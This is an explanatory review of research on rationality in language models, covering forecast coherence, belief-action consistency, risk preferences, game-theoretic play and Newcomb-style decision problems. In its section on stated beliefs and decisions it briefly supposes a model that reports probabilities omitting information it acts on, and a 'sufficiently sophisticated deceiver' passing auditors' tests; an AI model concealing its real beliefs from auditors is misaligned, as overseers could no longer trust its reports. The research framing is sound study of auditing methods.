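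GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.1994. On average, an auditor could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent without changing any of them by more than about 0.2 percentage points, but Mistral Small 3.2's answers would need changes of up to about 20 points. Rounding explains at most 0.00005 of the profit, so even GPT-OSS-120B was slightly incoherent, though it was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

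The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. All 15 models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157, probably because nobody can forecast a stock's next daily return much better than by using its past frequencies. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

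Questions that link events made the answers less coherent. When the researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks together and added questions about both at once, the opponent's average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit. Part of that rise could be automatic, because an opponent with more events to bet on can never do worse. So they also compared sets of eight events each, where some sets split one event completely into its parts and others did not. Answers for the sets with the complete split were less coherent by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

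The wording and grouping of the questions mattered too. These results are all for GPT-OSS-120B and next-day returns:

| Change to the questions | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns and start from those frequencies | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
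| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes, up to about ten times |

One of the notes mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. The most damaging notes expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An optimistic user might know something, and a headline contains information, so a model may reasonably change its forecast after reading either. But if the model raises its probability of a gain, it should lower its probability of a loss by the same amount.

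Random sampling explains little of this, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. The near-perfect result for 14 events in one prompt suggests that the model can make its forecasts fit together when it sees the questions side by side. Ordinary users don't ask that way, so an auditor who does will overestimate the coherence of the answers users receive. All this evidence comes from one forecasting task, and the ranking of the 15 models might change with different prompts.

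### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong. It can also be calibrated, which means that of the events to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Suppose that 20% of a client's meetings move, and four agents forecast each one:

| Stated chance of moving and of staying | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% for every meeting | Yes | No | 0.65 |
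| 20% and 85% for every meeting | No | Not quite | 0.16 |
| 20% and 80% for every meeting | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| 40% and 60% for the half that include all the moves, 0% and 100% for the rest | Yes | Yes | 0.12 |

The second agent loses money to a Dutch book, but its forecasts are far more useful than the first agent's. The fourth agent's forecasts are the most useful because it can distinguish some meetings from others.

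In practice, more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models from that year on questions from forecasting websites and news articles. They applied ten checks to groups of related questions. For example, if an agent gives a 10% chance of a rail strike, and a 50% chance that the meeting will be moved if there is a strike, it should give a 5% chance of both. Consistency correlated with accuracy overall. The correlation was above 0.9 for checks on conditional probabilities such as this one, but weak for some others.

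Their measure of inconsistency is also a guaranteed profit, but in a simulated market where an error of the same size yields more profit near 0% or 100%. Stating 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite scores 0.010, while stating 89% and 1% scores 0.057, although both sums miss 100% by ten points. Andrews and Sarkar's measure treats the two pairs alike. The difference matters to an auditor who cares about rare disasters, because raising a 1% risk to 11% is a much bigger revision than raising a 50% risk to 60%.

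Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't make them much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, found the profitable bets against its own answers and adjusted the answers to remove them. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on others, and its accuracy didn't improve. One reason may be that the errors are small. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the average Brier score, whatever happens. But the guaranteed improvement is the average squared change, which is only 0.00012 for the three stock probabilities. The correlation across models probably arises because better forecasters also reason better about related questions.

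Coherence tests are useful because they can be run before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasts for single days up to ten years ahead. If the probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which one.

### Do actions follow from stated beliefs?

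An agent could state coherent probabilities but ignore them when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

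Their first condition is that the stated probability should reflect all the information the model has that matters to its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 24 of those 40 have the disease and 6 of the other 60 do, the model is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill. Yet its diagnoses separate patients with a 60% risk from patients with a 10% risk, so it used information that its stated 30% left out.

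The second condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill.

Neither condition requires the auditor to know how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs of any agent in a very broad class, which includes agents that choose partly at random but are more likely to choose options with higher expected utility. If both conditions hold, some agent of essentially this kind could hold the stated beliefs and behave exactly as the model does, so no further test of the same data could reveal a mismatch.

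They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed and only Llama on fever clearly failed. Results for the other six were consistent with decisions that never moved the wrong way.

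So the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions, though they came close for the stronger models. The models may still be rational, because a model can act sensibly on better information than it reports. The cause may even be harmless, such as rounding. If a model reports both 27% and 33% as 30% and diagnoses only the patients at 33%, it fails the first condition although it acts on its beliefs. Random variation in the stated number from one answer to the next would have the same effect. Passing wouldn't prove that a model is honest, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet both conditions.

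Errors in stated beliefs also distort what an auditor infers about a model's values. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice fits different preferences under different beliefs. If a model diagnoses a disease that it considers 30% likely, it must treat a missed case as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it really considers the disease 60% likely, a missed case need be only two thirds as bad. (Another approach, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), is to infer the beliefs and test whether they predict decisions.)

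### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found a closer fit between estimates and decisions. The researchers offered models nine contracts in a row, each to write a short computer program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

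Every model was overconfident. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, the expected gain is 60 cents per contract, so accepting is reasonable by that estimate, but at a true rate of 50% the expected gain is zero. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in the estimated chance of success above which the model accepted. These thresholds predicted nearly all its decisions. They implied a utility that rose with money, as one would expect of a rational agent, and showed that the models were averse to risk.

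Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but was hardly better at predicting which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made roughly zero profit. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models. All these models are now old, and those in the contract experiment ran without reasoning, so newer systems may estimate their own abilities more accurately.

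Differences in the prompts may explain much of the contrast with the medical study. Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so the model made its decision just after writing its estimate. Yamin and colleagues asked for them in separate conversations. Barkan and colleagues also fitted the thresholds to the decisions afterwards, which makes agreement easier to find.

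Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offer a way to measure the two kinds of failure separately when the true probability is known. They compare three actions: the best one, the one that would be best if the stated probability were true, and the one the model takes. Belief loss is the extra cost of the second over the first. The optimisation residual is the extra cost of the third over the second. If the true chance of the meeting moving is 10%, the fixed ticket costs $100 on average and the flexible one $110:

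| Stated chance of a move | Ticket bought | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Flexible | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 10% | Flexible | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 20% | Fixed | $10 | −$10 | $0 |

In the last row, the agent's choice is better than its stated belief, as in many of the medical cases.

Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases. They asked separately for the probability of an outcome in a new case and for a decision at each of nine cost ratios. Several recent models with reasoning, including GPT-5.5, were perfect when the cases had at most one feature. Losses appeared as the number of features rose to five, mostly because the models' beliefs were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often made decisions that didn't match its stated probabilities, even in easy cases. When the researchers gave it the probabilities directly, it still chose the wrong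 action more than 10% of the time, whereas with reasoning it chose reliably.

They also tested the effect of the prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When its stated probability stayed in the conversation, its decisions improved, although its probabilities were no more accurate. An auditor who asks for a probability before a decision can therefore change the decision.

### Training for coherent beliefs

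Ordinary training can reward a model for giving incoherent probabilities. Dragonevskiy imagines a corpus by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it, each in a recognisable style. If the style identifies the author 80% of the time, a model that predicts the text as well as possible will give the claim a probability of 80% in the first style and 20% in the second. These are correct predictions about the authors, but they are inconsistent as probabilities for the claim. If the model bets at these probabilities, a user can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents in one style and sell it back for 80 cents in the other. More data of the same kind won't remove the difference, because the training never compares the two answers.

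To reduce this incoherence, Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty equal to the profit of an opponent who bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in a Russian and an English format. Incoherence about negations almost disappeared, even for claims that were not in the training data. But two of the four runs became coherent in a useless way, since a model can avoid the penalty by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme, consistent probabilities unrelated to the truth. When Dragonevskiy added a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts, eight of ten runs avoided this problem, with accuracy on facts as good as that of models trained without the opponent. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four still failed.

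An auditor should therefore check how confident a coherent model is. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no incoherence within a single format, but it was close to certain about nearly everything. For 13% of claims, its probabilities in the Russian and English formats differed enough to let an opponent profit by more than 0.25 per unit staked.

Coherence at one moment also doesn't determine how beliefs should change with evidence. Under Bayes' rule, an agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an agent thinks a client is equally likely to care mostly about price or mostly about time. If price-minded clients choose a cheap, slow flight 90% of the time and time-minded ones 30%, the agent should be 75% sure the client is price-minded after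 seeing them choose that flight. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, reports that language models only partly pass tests of such updating. For instance, their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt.

Training can also help. In early work on small models, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) found that training a model on its own generated texts gradually made its degrees of belief more coherent. Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead taught models to imitate a Bayesian program that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the program recommends one of three flights, receives the user's choice and updates its estimate of how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the flights the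 users actually preferred.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. On new cases, the model trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, and the one trained on the correct answers 69%. The untrained model was close to chance, which is 33%. The program's guesses may have worked better as training data because they depend only on the evidence so far, while in the early rounds the correct answer depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. However, the measure favours the first model, which was trained to match the program. Each user in this task also has four fixed preferences, which the program can represent completely, whereas it could not fully represent the preferences of a client who says "sort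 out my travel".

Training a model to state more accurate probabilities doesn't necessarily improve its decisions as much. Sun and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on hail forecasts, diagnoses of respiratory infections and the tables of past cases. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but decisions made in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved decisions, even at cost ratios the model hadn't seen, but improved its stated probabilities only slightly. Rewarding accurate probabilities and good decisions together improved both. The copies trained only on decisions lost much of their improvement in decisions when they had to state a probability first.

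## Experiments that tell one kind of rationality from another

An agent that passes every consistency test of its preferences and probabilities may maximise its average winnings, accept lower average winnings to avoid risk, prepare for the worst case, or share the habits of the people who wrote its training texts. To find out which, an auditor needs a signature test, which is a problem where two standards of rationality imply different answers.

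*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average, so an agent that maximises its average payoff takes it, while an agent that dislikes risk may take the $5. Both agents can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so only the choice distinguishes them.

Other signatures need two questions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, use this pair, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979:

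| Money received first | Sure option | Gamble | Final amount, sure option | Final amount, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Win $500 | 50% chance of winning $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| $2,000 | Lose $500 | 50% chance of losing $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

The final amounts are the same in both rows, but most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. No utility function over final wealth can strictly favour both of those choices. The pair therefore separates people from agents that care only about final wealth and are either risk-averse or risk-seeking. It doesn't identify an agent that maximises its average payoff, because both options are worth $1,500 on average, so such an agent is indifferent between them and could give the human answers by chance.

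### Payoff-maximising or human-like

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave risky choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They wrote three pairs of gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them, so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation. They gave each model every version ten times and compared its pattern of choices with people's and with that of a hypothetical agent that always maximises its average payoff.

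The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser, while the conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. None of the models behaved much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people. People had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser, probably because Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

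The conversational models were more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses. On both counts, people were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones, so the conversational models' failure to maximise payoffs is not enough to call them human-like.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for the difference between the groups. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was in the conversational group, while the version trained for mathematics was in the reasoning group.

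Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The conversational models then moved a long way from payoff maximisation, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little. Some movement may be sensible, since a short list can misrepresent the odds. Suppose the choice is between $72 for certain and a 70% chance of $100. A payoff maximiser that knows the odds takes the $72, but one that instead sees 15 wins in 20 tries estimates the chance at 75% and gambles. Misleading lists wouldn't explain why the conversational models moved so much further than the other two. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising payoffs when they saw the list.

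The choices show that people and models differ, but not why. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, and both fitted about equally well. In one, people were extremely averse to risk, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 1 is neutral. In the other, they scored 0.87, the same as GPT-5.1, and differed from it mainly in choosing almost at random when facing losses.

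Older models combined the two kinds of rationality. Bini and colleagues asked 12 models six questions about preferences, such as the pair above, and ten about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. They collected 100 answers per question. Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were rational on each of the ten belief questions and human-like on five of the six preference questions. Larger and newer models were generally more rational about beliefs and more human-like in their preferences.

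A forecasting task gave similar results. The models received a chart of 40 values, each equal to some fraction of the previous one plus random noise, and predicted the next. If the fraction is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10. People typically guess too high because they expect the last value to persist. The small models made the same mistake. The large models forecast the next value well, but they also made this mistake when forecasting five steps ahead.

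Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval makes a model's preferences more human-like. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* gives some reason to doubt this. It compared open models at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from the stage that teaches human preferences. All of Bini and colleagues' models date from before reasoning models became common, so the trend towards human-like preferences may not have continued. Their scoring would also misclassify a modern payoff maximiser. They count an answer to the pair of questions above as rational only if the model takes the sure option both times, so they would class gambling both times as "other", even though it is just as consistent.

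Tak and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by switching it on and off. With reasoning on, models complied better with the four axioms of expected utility. The team then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. It switched sharply from choosing the sure amount to choosing the gamble when the gamble became worth more on average, and it showed little sign of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

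Yet the same model nearly always avoided a bet with unknown odds when it could take one with a known 50% chance. It may be following the worst-case rule that Appel and Kosoy proposed, or it may be indifferent between the two bets, as a payoff maximiser would be if it considered both outcomes of the unknown bet equally likely. An auditor could again check for indifference by raising the prize on the unknown bet by a few dollars. This would make a payoff maximiser switch to the unknown bet, but not an agent that prepares for the worst.

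When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt told it to be angry, it sometimes gambled even when the sure amount was worth more. Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by altering the model's activations, which shifted its choices less and in a more human-like way. The model still mostly satisfied the axioms in both cases, so a consistency test alone would have barely detected a change that reversed many of its choices.

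### Games: dominance and depth

Other players make a choice harder because the best move may depend on what they do. A dominant strategy is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, so a player who finds one doesn't need to predict their moves.

Researchers often study strategic thinking with a guessing game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as one half, wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 25. A player who expects everyone else to do this picks 12 or 13, and the next step is 6. Further steps lead to 0, the Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own number.

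In *Strategizing with AI*, published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) ran 16 versions of this game with five models and compared the results with those of people in earlier experiments. Each model gave 50 answers for each version, according to *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026). When the target was half the average, the average pick was about 27 for people, 12.72 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.00 for Llama 4 Maverick. These correspond to roughly one, two and between four and five steps of reasoning. The models also adapted to the rules. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o picked higher numbers when the target depended on the highest number instead of the average.

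Reasoning through more steps doesn't always help a player win. In a large group of people who average 27, the winning number is between 13 and 14. Claude Sonnet 4's average choice would be almost exactly right, and Llama's would probably lose. The equilibrium is the best choice only if the others play it too, so a low number may show either deep reasoning or a poor prediction of the opponents. The opponents' choices may also depend on whom they think they are playing. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

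The two-player version is a cleaner signature test because 0 is a dominant strategy. Suppose the target is two thirds of the average and the players choose 10 and 40. The average is 25 and the target is about 17, so 10 wins. The lower number always wins, so a player who picks 0 can at worst tie. Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models picked low numbers, but none of their written explanations correctly identified the dominant strategy. The models guessed how the opponent would probably play, which is unnecessary when a dominant strategy exists.

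That shows a gap in what the models wrote, which matters less if they still choose 0. The gap may also have closed, since all five models are now old. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) already found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, played the two-player game more rationally than people, while GPT-4 did not.

A dominant strategy is also useful for testing the effect of wording. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is dominant because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

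Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which three models played this game and three others, 300 times per condition. One prompt described a business meeting and another a conversation between friends. They reconstructed these rates of cooperation from published charts:

| Game | Model | Business meeting | Friends |
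|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (defecting is dominant) | GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% |
| | GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% |
| | Llama 2 | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| Prisoner's Delight (cooperating is dominant) | GPT-3.5 | 19.0% | 43.3% |
| | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| | Llama 2 | 86.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 chose the dominant strategy every time in both games when the story was a business meeting, but it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs when the story was about friends. GPT-3.5's choices changed least between the two stories, but it chose the inferior option most of the time in Prisoner's Delight. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting stability separately from skill.

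They treat GPT-4's switch as a failure of robustness because the payoffs stayed the same. Whether it was a failure depends on what the points mean. If friends value each other's points as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each of them, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is the dominant strategy. GPT-4 may have been right to assume that friends care about each other, unless the prompt made clear that only its own points counted.

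Translation is a tougher test because it shouldn't change who the players are. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas when the language changed from English to Vietnamese. Models that incurred lower penalties in one language tended to incur higher ones in the other.

### Newcomb's problem

Two agents that maximise expected utility can still disagree, because the formula doesn't determine which probabilities to use. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box,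 and nothing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about, and the choice can't change what is already in the box. If the million is there with probability q, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes, Nozick found both arguments seemingly valid, and philosophers still disagree.

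*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes critics' long-standing complaint that nobody will ever face such a predictor. The situation is easy to arrange for an AI agent, because a company could run a copy of the agent on the same question the day before and use the copy's answer as its prediction.

A third theory, functional decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in any copy or accurate simulation. The theories give different patterns of answers:

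| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy, $1,000,000 | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The same with $1,001 in place of the million | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion: a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, which is otherwise harmless | Smoke | Don't smoke, on a simple reading | Smoke |

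In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about such problems, which is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has two parts. The first has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and random guessing scores 40%. The second has 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box. The 2024 study found that models that scored higher on the first part were more likely to favour one box.

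Current models know the theories well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first part correctly.

The attitude questions are harder to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes one about whether an assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that their program will train an AI to follow causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as support for causal decision theory. But a model might also answer "No" because it sees no duty to comment, and a signature test fails if agents can reach the same answer for unrelated reasons.

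*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of seven models from early 2026, covered several problems. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, six chose to smoke and one declined to answer. These answers fit functional decision theory better than causal or evidential decision theory, though some defenders of evidential decision theory argue that it also permits smoking.

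The models were also asked whether they would change their answer if the million became $1,001. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. The author took this as a sign that they had calculated and the others had reasoned from principle. But with a 99% accurate predictor, one box is then worth about $991 and two boxes about $1,010, so evidential decision theory recommends switching. Grok worked out almost the same sums as DeepSeek and still took one box. Under evidential decision theory, one box is better only if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate, so Grok's answer doesn't follow from its own calculation under any of the three theories.

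### Acting on a theory

A model that can explain evidential decision theory may not follow it in a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level of similarity.

If the other player makes the same choice as an evidential reasoner with probability s, then with the payoffs above the reasoner expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) from defecting. It therefore cooperates when s is above 75%, whereas a causal reasoner defects whatever the value of s. The evidential reasoner's threshold falls to 50% if it assumes instead that a player who doesn't mirror its choice always defects.

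Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. This is roughly what evidential reasoning predicts. General kindness can't explain it, because a kind model would also cooperate with a dissimilar player. GPT-5.4 mini defected every time, even at 100%, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 fitted neither theory, since its cooperation rose to 70% at a similarity score of 80% and then fell to zero. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine models, chose more or less at random.

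A second experiment weakens the evidential interpretation. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which test had produced the similarity score, and in some cases the test only compared random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score is no evidence of how the other player will choose, so an evidential reasoner should ignore it. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the score as noise, but when the score reached 100%, one cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. At least some of the apparent evidential reasoning was a reaction to the word "similar".

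Bini and colleagues found another gap between knowledge and action when they gave models a summary of the biases Kahneman and Tversky had discovered and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about those biases, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. A one-sentence instruction to act as a rational investor did better, but raised rational answers on preference questions by only 4.3%.

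### One system, several profiles

GPT-4 took part in several of these experiments, possibly in different versions, and it did not show a single kind of rationality:

| Test | GPT-4's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ten questions about beliefs | Mostly rational on eight |
| Six questions about preferences | Mostly human-like on three |
| Prisoner's Dilemma as a business meeting | Chose the dominant strategy every time |
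| Prisoner's Dilemma between friends | Cooperated 98.7% of the time |

The first two rows could describe one stable agent with accurate beliefs and human tastes. To explain the last two, we must also assume that GPT-4 adopts the values of whichever character the prompt suggests. Other experiments support this assumption. In the guessing game, models told to act as people who score poorly on a test of reflection picked higher numbers, as such people do.

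Changes to the prompt may affect reasoning models less. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, order, framing and requests for explanations hardly affected the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. But that experiment used only three pairs of gambles, each with a clear numerical answer. Qwen3-4B was also reasoning when a fearful prompt stopped it from gambling.

Even within one game, small details can change a model's behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest similarity scores when Kundu and colleagues didn't say where the score came from, but its cooperation rose steadily with the score when they named a source.

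### Reciting the textbook

Many signature tests are famous, and a model that has read the standard answer can repeat it without being disposed to act that way. A reader of *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name that forum members use but few academic philosophers do. The models' answers also suggest that they learned from the forum. They chose one box, as LessWrong users typically do, whereas the most common choice among professional philosophers in a 2020 survey was two boxes, with about 39%. Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* reports that models often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. They might have learned from the same texts or found the same good arguments, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

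An auditor can change the problem so that the standard answer becomes wrong. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only half the time, taking one box is worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000, so all three theories recommend taking both. A model that still takes one box is probably repeating a memorized answer.

Another check is to keep the structure of Newcomb's problem but change its familiar details. Suppose an AI travel agent comes to a page that offers its client a $5 voucher. According to the page, the hotel showed the same offer to a copy of the agent yesterday, and has already credited the client with $100 if the copy declined. If copies agree 99% of the time, declining is worth $99 and accepting $6 under evidential reasoning, while under causal reasoning the agent should take the voucher. A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but accepts the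 voucher here has learned an answer to the original problem without acting on the theory behind it.

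## Prediction studies: how far behaviour in human situations can be forecast

A traveller who hands an agent a refund dispute because it once found them a good hotel is forecasting how it will behave. Prediction studies compare such forecasts with what the system then does. An accuracy score means little unless we know who made the forecast, what they had seen, and how well a simpler method would have done. For example, if an agent buys the flexible ticket on 90 trips out of 100, anyone who always answers "flexible" will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything else about it.

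### What people expect of a model

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked ordinary people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their first estimate. When they did change it, they followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to learn. That model predicts, for instance, that people change their estimate more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

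A model's abilities don't cluster the way a person's do. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve a hard problem may give it all three kinds of work, and it will fail at one of them. A weaker model that can only do arithmetic makes no mistakes if the user trusts it only with arithmetic. Llama 2 70B was a little like the first model. It kept track of who was playing where in one puzzle about a soccer match but failed on an almost identical one.

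Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. GPT-4 fitted expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, if users rely on a model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it. If users wait until they are 99% sure, GPT-4 fitted worst, scoring 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca 7B fitted best, scoring 0.392. That gap is small, all eight models are now old, and the small model simulated the "users" in this step. Still, the result suggests that people can place more misplaced trust in a better model.

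A later paper, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), found a correlation of 0.39 between people's ideas of what would motivate a model and the models' own reports. People's ideas of what motivates other people correlated with those reports at least as strongly, at 0.47. Both figures measure agreement with what models report about themselves, which may differ from what they do.

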